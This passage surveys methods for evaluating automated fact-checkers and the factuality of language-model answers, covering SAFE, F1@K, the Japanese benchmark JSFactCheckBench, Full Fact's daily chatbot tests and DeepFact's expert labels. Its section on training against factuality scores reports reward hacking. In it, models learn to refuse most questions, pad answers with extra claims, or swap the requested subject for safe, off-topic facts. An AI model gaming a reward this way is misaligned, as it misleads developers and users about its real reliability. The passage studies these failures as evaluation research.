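FacTool writes both of its search queries before it retrieves any evidence. Later checkers search step by step and often skip the search. FIRE, built by Xie and colleagues, prompts a language model for either a verdict or a search query. If the model returns a query, FIRE runs the search and prompts the model again with the results, until the model is confident or reaches a limit. Compared with earlier checkers, FIRE cut the cost of running the language model by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. The agent that Zheng and colleagues trained groups an answer's claims by subject and searches only for groups that contain at least one claim it is unsure about. Skipping searches is risky because a false claim that the model confidently rates as true may never be checked against outside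 evidence.

*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses among Google, Wikipedia and databases of scientific papers, and stores what it finds for later claims about the same people or things. On five test sets, reusing this evidence reduced the number of tool calls from 1,840 to 948. Cao and colleagues also ran several checkers on FacTool's 233 factual claims, using GPT-4o as the language model in each. One checker in the table, SAFE, searches Google several times for each claim. The table's last row is calculated from results that Chern and colleagues published in 2023.

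| Checker | F1 for "true" | F1 for "false" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SAFE | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| FIRE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| MERMAID | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| FacTool with GPT-4, 2023 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

MERMAID scores 9 points higher than FacTool when both use GPT-4o, but this only matches FacTool's score with GPT-4 three years earlier. With the newer GPT-5-mini, MERMAID reaches 0.81. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the web has changed since 2023, but it shows little progress on these claims.

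The labels may be part of the reason. Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 cases from three test sets, including FacTool's, in which their checker disagreed with the label. They judged the checker right in 89 cases and the label right in 55, and could not decide the other 22. They relied on evidence the checker had retrieved, which may have favoured it. One claim labelled false was that Justice William O. Douglas was still alive in 1980. He died in January of that year, so the claim was true for the first few weeks of the year. Vague claims are still a problem, as they were in 2023. One claim is that Mexico has significant Protestant populations, and whether about 12% is significant depends on the reader.

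Recent models also need tools less for well-known facts. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims from subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. The claims were evidently easy, since the model was right on 92 without tools and on 93 with web search. Yang's own agent, which can also search for papers, run code and answer "uncertain", answered "uncertain" on six claims and was right on 87 of the other 89.

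Checkers also still reason badly from good evidence, at least when they use small models. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a model with 9 billion parameters a collection of passages so small that almost any search would find the right ones. The model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It decided on the other 18, but automatic rules overturned its verdict because the rest of its reply did not support it. For example, when checking a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the sentence that contradicts the claim and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules caught the inconsistency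 but changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Agents that planned their own searches made two to nine times as many calls to the model but were not consistently more accurate. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate searches made up the loss. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), which presents a tool for checking a text claim by claim, attributes most of the tool's errors to failed retrieval. Developers therefore have to measure retrieval and judgement separately to know which to improve.

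Several newer checkers have a verdict for claims they cannot settle. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses "unknown" for statements without enough evidence, but counts a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content as wrong. *FactReview* (2026) describes a checker for scientific papers that runs a paper's own code where a claim depends on it, instead of comparing model-generated programs. If the code or data are missing, the checker records why the test could not run.

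A separate label for conflicting evidence has not solved that problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared checkers on several test sets and found F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.20 for this label. On AVeriTeC, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a search tool scored 0.82 on refuted claims but 0.00 on claims with conflicting evidence, where random guessing scored 0.14. The paper suggests that the label is poorly defined and traces most of the failures it examined to annotation problems.

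## SAFE: web evidence, answer length and missing facts

FActScore and FacTool check only the claims a model makes, so neither lowers the score for facts the model leaves out. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, along with a set of questions called LongFact and a score meant to account for missing facts.

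GPT-4 wrote the LongFact questions, which cover 38 topics and ask about a concept or a specific object, such as a person, an event or a company. Researchers often use 250 of the object questions and add a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible", as *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) describes. An answer can therefore run to several paragraphs and contain more than a hundred claims.

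### From answer to verdict

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions one of his films and names its director. SAFE first splits such an answer into claims, using FActScore's instructions almost unchanged. One claim might be "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". SAFE then makes each claim self-contained, so "the film" becomes *The Devil's Advocate*. Next, a language model decides whether each claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE ignores those that are not. For each remaining claim, the model searches Google five times by default, reading the results before it writes the next query. Finally, it judges whether the results support the claim.

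Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticize the way SAFE splits text into claims. From a passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. It also extracted "3.2 is a number". Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left SAFE's relevance check out of this comparison, though it might have removed some of the worst claims. But they also found that the check discards claims worth verifying. Zhao and colleagues consider it unnecessary because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied.

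### Better than human annotators?

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The DeepMind researchers themselves judged 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. They also found SAFE about 20 times cheaper than the annotators, and concluded that language models can achieve "superhuman" performance at this task.

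If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, these figures imply that SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims and the annotators on at most 79%. But the sample contained only disagreements, so it left out any claims that both had misjudged in the same way.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that "superhuman" here seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. ForkLog reproduced a longer version of his post, in which he added that he could not find out much about the human raters.

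The human labels came from the FActScore study. Its annotators were freelance fact-checkers whom Min and colleagues had tested and paid $15 to $25 an hour, so they were better qualified than Marcus supposed. But most claims had only one annotator, who could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. If the DeepMind researchers counted a claim as true whenever any reliable page confirmed it, then in some of SAFE's 76 wins the annotator had correctly followed narrower instructions.

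Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged every claim, and the majority verdict was used as the label. The annotators agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.77). SAFE matched the majority on 84% of the claims, and FActScore's automatic estimator matched it on 70%. SAFE agreed with the annotators more often than it had in DeepMind's comparison, which suggests that many of the original disagreements were due to the knowledge source, although the two tests differed in other ways too.

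SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer in this test, about an eighth of the $4 for human annotation of a biography in the FActScore study. A simpler method, BAFE, agreed with the annotators more often (89%) and cost $0.07. It first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results and that extra results could distract the model making the final judgment.

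### Wikipedia or the web

The label for the claim about Taylor Hackford depends on the source. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so a grader that checks only that page marks the claim as unsupported. The film's page lists Hackford as the director, and a web search easily finds that page.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) checked about 28 claims in each of 489 biographies written by Llama 3.1, a small open model. The same verifier judged each claim twice, once against web search results and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. The two verdicts agreed on only 73% of the claims. The model's factual precision was 35% with web evidence but 14% with Wikipedia. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported was also supported on the web, so most of the difference came from claims that only the web search confirmed.

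By these figures, the web supported at least 29% of the claims that the Wikipedia article did not. Min and colleagues, checking by hand, found such support for three in 30. The automatic verifier probably accounts for some of the gap, because it read only short extracts of the article.

Changing the source of evidence also changed the ranking of models. Two versions of Llama that developers had trained to be more factual scored slightly below the model without that training when checked against web evidence, but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

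Web search is not a perfect standard either. Two of the study's authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, which also relies on Google results. They agreed on 78% of the claims (a kappa of 0.50), and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not really claims. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

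VeriScore's scores are therefore probably too low. If those two rates held for all of Llama's biography claims, about 57% would be supported, instead of the 35% that VeriScore reported. This estimate is rough because it ignores the claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators also had to judge by the search results, so they would not have caught a true claim for which the search found no evidence.

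### Precision falls as answers get longer

Grading on factual precision alone favours short answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For subjects from LongFact, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Min and colleagues had suggested that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, researchers put an error, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left as GPT-4o had written it. The decline in precision as the text went on had more to do with the model running out of things it knew well than with early mistakes. Precision dropped more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it moved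 on to others.

A grader meant to reward thorough answers must therefore also measure factual recall. But nobody can list everything that an answer about the Hendra virus should contain. SAFE replaces the list with a number, *K*, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the number of supported facts a user wants.

### F1@K

If an answer contains *T* relevant claims and *S* of them are supported, its factual precision is *S* / *T*. Its recall at *K* is *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*. F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer with no supported claims scores 0. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, this works out as

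F1@*K* = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

An answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90. With *K* = 64, its recall is 45/64, or 0.70, and its F1@*K* is 0.79. With *K* = 178, its recall falls to 0.25 and its F1@*K* to 0.39. Choosing *K* therefore amounts to choosing a preferred length. A user who wants a short, accurate answer has no reason to prefer one with 178 facts, and some subjects have fewer known facts than that.

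A high *K* also rewards guessing. Until an answer reaches *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The same rule applies to SimpleQA's F. At a score of 0.39, even a claim with a 20% chance of being right raises the score on average. Suppose the model adds 100 claims to the answer and only 30 are supported. Its precision falls from 0.90 to 0.50, but with *K* = 178 its score rises from 0.39 to 0.46. With *K* = 64 the score falls from 0.79 to 0.67, because a 30% chance of being right is less than half of 0.79.

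Recall at *K* counts trivial facts, like those in the padded biographies, as much as important ones. An answer could give 64 correct details about the discovery and classification of the Hendra virus, never mention that people catch it from horses, and still get full recall.

Researchers set *K* in different ways. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Adding a model that makes more claims to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the same biographies from untrained Llama scored 0.44 with *K* = 5 and 0.33 with *K* = 29. The two *K* values came from different groups of models. The ranking of the six models was the same with both values.

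Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims next to precision instead. This avoids choosing a length, but readers must decide how much precision an extra fact is worth.

### Training a model to score well

Developers also use factuality scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then tends to learn whatever raises the score, even when it doesn't improve the answer.

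A model can get a higher factuality score by answering less often. KnowRL, a training method for short questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* averages 3*p* − 1 points by answering, so answering earns more than declining only if *p* is above two thirds. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested the model released by KnowRL's developers on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that its score had risen from 2.0% to 5.7%. But that score leaves out refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

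Training on F1@*K* can have the opposite effect. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trained small models to prefer answers with an F1@100 above 0.75. Gemma-2B's score on LongFact rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but its answers doubled in length, from 67 claims to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. An answer with 135 claims and the old precision would score about 87, so the extra length can account for practically the whole gain. Users may well want the extra detail, but the model did not become much more reliable.

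A model can also replace what was asked for with safer content. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

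reward = *S* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is close to precision, but the added 1 slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 and an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98. The second part rewards detail. For the third part, a language model compares the answer with one from the untrained model. λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count. The table shows how each combination affected Llama 3.1, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

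| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

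The second combination, precision and detail, scored best on both factuality measures and worst with GPT-4o as the judge. Chen and colleagues found that its answers included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Rewarding the judge's preference lowered precision by about 6 points but made the answers more useful. Chen and colleagues chose the combination of precision and the judge's preference as their main version. They did not have people check the results, and they used VeriScore for both training and the final test, though with different language models inside it.

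### Five training methods under equal conditions

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares this method, which it calls FactGRPO, with KnowRL, FactAlign, FLAME and FAITH. The same Llama model was trained with each method, and all the biographies were graded with VeriScore. The last column gives the precision after a language model had filtered out claims irrelevant to the request.

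| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it answers in about three words. Its F1@20 after filtering is 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model. FactGRPO scores 0.34. This is the only meaningful improvement on the biographies, and it is no longer statistically significant if *K* is 23 instead of 20.

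This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' method, because the rerun used only about a tenth of their training steps and adjusted a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, precision on biographies rose by 21 points. In an earlier run that was as short as the rerun but left out the judge's preference, precision rose by 1 point and the number of supported claims fell.

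FactAlign did better in a separate test of a trained Llama 3 model that its developers had released. On 190 LongFact questions graded with SAFE, the model's precision was 73.0%, up from 67.5% before training. Its answers did not get longer, so this gain, unlike Gemma's, was in accuracy.

The rerun of FactGRPO also produced plenty of drift. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model answered that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave a short biography of the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. The judge's preference contributed at most 0.1 to this reward, too little to outweigh such scores.

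But training did not clearly cause the drift. Removing irrelevant claims from the biographies lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 points and FactGRPO's by 4. On a set of more varied questions, the untrained model lost 13 points and FactGRPO lost 15. Irrelevant claims were common enough to affect every model that wrote long answers, which is a good argument for a relevance check like SAFE's. However, the check is hard to automate. In the audit of 300 claims, where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the language model's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

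## Two fact-checking benchmarks: answers that depend on date, place and importance

SAFE counts every relevant claim equally, as FActScore does, and gives each one a single verdict. A single verdict works for an actor's date of birth, but less well for a tax rate, which can change every year, or a voting rule that applies in England but not in Scotland. Two projects published in October 2026 address such claims. JSFactCheckBench is a Japanese test set for graders in which every label comes with a date, a level of importance and a restricted choice of sources. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff judge the answers.

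### Three controls on a label

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had two models each answer 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. They split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims, and three professional annotators judged every claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. The annotators found 929 claims supported and 250 refuted. The evidence was inconclusive for another 559, and the other 175 were opinions or other statements that could not be checked. Of the claims that were either supported or refuted, 21% were false, but the answers came from models of 2023 and 2024, so current chatbots may do better.

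Each label holds for a reference time, which is the day the researchers collected the evidence unless the claim names a date. If the claim is that Alice runs Company X and the reference time is January 2025, the label is still correct if she resigns in February. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 39 of the 85 questions (46%) can change. For 21 of them, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, the answer could change within a year.

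The annotators also labelled how important each claim is to the question. A claim is "main" if it could stand alone as a full or partial answer. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is a main claim, "It became the capital in 1869" is a side remark, and a comment on Osaka's food is irrelevant. Of the 1,913 claims, a quarter are main, about 65% are side remarks and 9% are irrelevant.

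One question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model incorrectly replied that there is normally a fee, but gave the correct number to dial, 119. Suppose an answer makes this mistake and adds four correct side remarks. Its factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 4/5, or 80%, although a reader who believed it might hesitate to call for help. An answer that gets the fee right but one of its four side remarks wrong also scores 80%. If only main claims are counted, the first answer scores 0% and the second 100%.

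VetScore combines such judgements into one weighted number, while Niwa and colleagues report results for main claims and side remarks separately, which avoids having to choose a weight. With a single weighted score, the first ambulance answer would still get 50% if the wrong claim about the fee counted as much as the four side remarks together.

Weighting claims by importance may hardly change average factual precision over many answers. In JSFactCheckBench, 22% of the main claims with a clear verdict were false, and so were 22% of the side remarks.

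The last control is a fixed list of 1,397 web domains from which evidence may come. It covers Japanese government bodies, universities, companies, news organizations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on certain topics. Niwa and colleagues left out two fact-checking sites because a grader could simply copy their verdicts. The annotators saw up to ten pages per claim, and only two claims had no pages. When the annotators could not reach a verdict, it was almost always because the pages they had did not settle the claim.

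A fixed list of approved sources makes the labels easier to reproduce, but someone has to decide which sources belong on it. Twelve of the questions concern nuclear energy, and the list includes the government and the power companies even though they are parties to that argument. The list also approves whole domains, so a company's advertising counts as much as its financial accounts.

When a claim said that something had not happened, and none of the candidate pages mentioned the event, the annotators counted the claim as supported. They did this, for example, with the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat from April 2024. The tested models were not given this rule. Their instructions were to answer "not enough information" when the evidence could not decide a claim, so a model that followed them here would be marked wrong.

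### Six models as graders

Niwa and colleagues tested four small open models adapted for Japanese, along with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the human label when given the claim and a long extract from the page the annotators had used. A model that labelled every claim "supported" would match the human label 53% of the time.

| Grader | All claims | Main claims | Side remarks | Irrelevant claims |
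|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 80.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% |

All six models were less accurate on main claims than on side remarks, by 3.6 to 12.4 points. The difference is statistically significant for three (Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5). Main claims and side remarks have almost the same mix of labels, so the mix cannot be the cause. Main claims may be harder because they address the point on which the original post was misleading.

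Sonnet 5 has the highest overall accuracy, but three other models are more accurate on main claims. If main claims counted about one and a half times as much as other claims, GPT-5.1 would tie with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's overall lead is too small to be meaningful, while GPT-5.1's lead on main claims is statistically significant.

Niwa and colleagues also varied the evidence. The next table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Random guessing scores 0.313. The models were given the reference time in every row.

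| Evidence | Llama-3.1-Swallow | Qwen3-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | Mistral-Nemo-Ja | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.418 | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.593 |
| Passage the annotators quoted | 0.684 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Long extract from that page | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.726 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.521 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
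| The same, plus the question and full answer | 0.353 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.324 | 0.690 | 0.691 |

The open models scored 0.03 to 0.08 lower when they had to pick the right page out of ten, and the two commercial models scored less than 0.02 lower. According to the paper, the gap between the best and worst model triples, from 0.08 to 0.25, when models have to pick the source instead of receiving the passage, but that comparison leaves out the reference time. When the date is stated, the gap grows only from 0.11 to 0.19, and nearly all of the increase comes from Llama-3.1-Swallow.

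None of the models had to search the web, because a search engine had already found the pages. The extracts always included any passage the annotators had quoted. The scores therefore don't reflect the effect of failed searches, which Pavlíček and colleagues found to be harmful.

Adding the question and the full answer harmed the open models' grading much more. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported" when given only the claim and the annotators' passage, and 93% when also given the answer, even though it was instructed not to treat the answer as evidence. A grader needs the question to judge a claim's importance, so a developer using a small model should probably have it judge truth first, from the claim and the evidence alone, and then judge importance in a separate step.

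Stating the reference time made little consistent difference. It raised Llama-3.1-Swallow's score with ten pages from 0.458 to 0.521 but lowered Qwen3-Swallow's score with the quoted passage from 0.695 to 0.666. For three of the six models, it had no significant effect under any condition. The evidence was collected on the reference date, so a model that relied on it could usually reach the right verdict without knowing the date. The date should matter more once the labels are a few years old and a grader can find newer pages that contradict them.

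### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

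Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions, no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or did not recognize that a policy or figure had changed. In a typical case from a separate test by the consumer group Which?, chatbots quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

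Other errors concerned place. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many matters, and Full Fact found that several models gave one broad answer as if it applied to all four. The Open Data Institute (ODI) compared models' answers with the government website gov.uk and found, for example, that one model wrongly said the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Scotland replaced that grant with its own payment in 2018, so the answer was once correct, and the grant is still available in England.

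Claims about voter ID are even harder to grade, because the rule depends on the election as well as the place. A voter in Glasgow has to show identification at a UK general election but not at an election to the Scottish Parliament. A grader can't mark "You need ID to vote" true or false without knowing which election it refers to. Local Government Lawyer reported that the think tank Demos had found chatbots giving wrong information about voter ID, and the wrong election date, before the 2026 Scottish election.

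Demos tested the chatbots on a single day, so its results cannot show whether their answers would change the next day. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same 20 of 22 questions right, while another gets each question right on ten days out of eleven. Both average 20 correct answers a day. The first is unreliable on two subjects and the second on all of them, but only repeating the questions can reveal this difference. Full Fact tested daily and found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

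### One question, asked twice

An earlier trial by Full Fact, begun in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model's answer has changed. Reporters asked several models about a false claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards. One question was whether Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK.

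Grok correctly replied that he had not, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the invented quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Both replies got the main claim right, but each contained a different false side remark. A grader that checked only the main claim would mark the replies as consistent and correct. One that computed factual precision might also give them similar scores, because one error had replaced another. Only a comparison of the individual claims would show that the error had changed.

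The two errors also call for different evidence. A grader has to search for the quotation and decide that finding nothing is enough to reject it. It needs to know the date to reject the statement about the mayor, which was true until Mamdani took office on 1 January 2026.

Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before it published its articles and six afterwards. It did not say how many answers were right, so these figures do not give an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and supplied links to social media posts rather than the images or videos. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbots could already find the published fact checks. Niwa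 and colleagues had excluded fact-checking sites to avoid this problem.

### What a grader could take over

With a date, a place and a list of sources, a grader could check factuality and timeliness much as the models in the Japanese test did. Those models were not accurate enough to work alone. Even when GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were given the right page, their labels differed from the human label on about a quarter of all claims, and more often on main claims. Stronger models are now available and may do better. For now, people could check only the main claims, which would cut the number of claims to label by three quarters. Someone would still have to identify the main claims, and Niwa and colleagues did not test whether a model can. When two more annotators rechecked 50 claims, all the importance labels agreed for 96% of them, which suggests that the task is at least well defined.

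Full Fact's plan for the project, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and to differently worded versions of a question. This is probably the easiest criterion to automate, because a grader can detect that an answer has changed without determining which version is true. Automating it would also save the most work, since asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. But under this definition, a chatbot that switches to a new tax rate on the right day would count as less consistent than one that keeps quoting last year's. To apply the criterion fairly, a grader would need the dates on which each benchmark answer starts and stops being correct.

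When the right answer depends on where the user lives, an editor has to decide before grading starts whether a good answer should cover all four UK nations, ask where the user lives, or assume England and say so. People rarely mention where they live, and Which? found that chatbots sometimes answered as if the user were American when the question did not name the UK. Once the editor's decision is written into the benchmark answer, a grader can check whether a response follows it.

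The work of checking transparency can be split similarly between a grader and people. A grader can confirm that an answer cites a source on an approved list, but people have to write the list. Civic responsibility requires the most human judgment. JSFactCheckBench excludes statements such as "The government should be more transparent" from its tests of graders, because no evidence could make them true or false. Full Fact's staff have to decide whether an answer containing such statements is balanced, and two careful editors could disagree.

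Both projects are also small, and each covers only one country. Niwa and colleagues could reuse their method in another country, but they would need a new list of sources. Because their benchmark has only 85 questions, they warn against ranking models on small differences. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong about British public life in general. People will have to keep revising both sets of answers, which will go out of date as some of EVOUNA's gold answers did. Daily testing could help, because if several chatbots change their answer to the same question in the same week, an editor has good reason to check whether the rule has changed.

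## DeepFact and NewsBench: how reliable expert labels are

A wrong human label can cause a correct grader to be marked wrong. Almost anyone can recheck the label on a claim about an actor's birthplace, but few people are qualified to check a claim from a technical research report even once. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these experts label such claims correctly.

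DeepFact used deep research reports, long literature reviews that an AI agent writes after searching the web. It recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI systems wrote the reports, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students picked 15 reports in total, which implies that there were only five students.

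The students checked about 40 sentences per report, mostly ones central to the report's argument or ones that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. Each sentence counted as one claim and failed if any part of it was unsupported. Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The students knew that there were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

### Planted errors

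Huang and colleagues made 120 of the test claims by putting an error into a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding about antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed the share of soil bacteria with a resistance gene from "one in 1,000" to one in 300. A third sentence said a study had found persistence to be one of several factors linked to language learners' listening scores, and they changed it to the main factor. The other 23 claims were unaltered sentences that made narrow factual statements. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one.

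The specialists labeled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 83.9%, because 120 of the claims were altered to be wrong. The 60.8% therefore mostly measures how often specialists notice a planted error. They could not have known that most test claims were altered, and always answering "unsupported" would have been wrong on the roughly three quarters of genuine sentences that were supported. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes were on true claims, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims, or 28% to 47%.

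The experts' ordinary labels could be much more accurate than 60.8%. Suppose the experts accepted 22 of the 23 true claims and caught 65 of the 120 altered ones, for the same total of 87 correct. At those rates, they would label about 84% of the genuine sentences correctly. Huang and colleagues report only the combined figure, so the real split is unknown. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to notice than natural ones.

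The known answers themselves seem sound. About a month after the annotation ended, the students saw the test claims and how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the answers. (It is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong once someone has pointed out the error.)

Adding more specialists might not help. In a pilot, researchers who checked reports just outside their specialism were slower and made more mistakes. Second annotators often deferred to the person who knew the subject better, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

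### Letting models challenge the labels

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called audit-then-score. When a model's verdict differs from the benchmark's label, the model submits its verdict with evidence. An expert compares this submission with the reasoning behind the existing label and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The model receives its score only after this review. The same students audited three agents in turn.

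| Round | Agent the experts audited | Accuracy on the test claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

After the first audit, the labels were still less accurate than labeling every claim "unsupported" would have been. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which offers a checklist for benchmark auditors, recommends that a score on a task with two possible answers beat the score from always giving the most common answer by at least two standard errors. Only the last round meets that standard, with a lead of 7 points where two standard errors are about 5 points.

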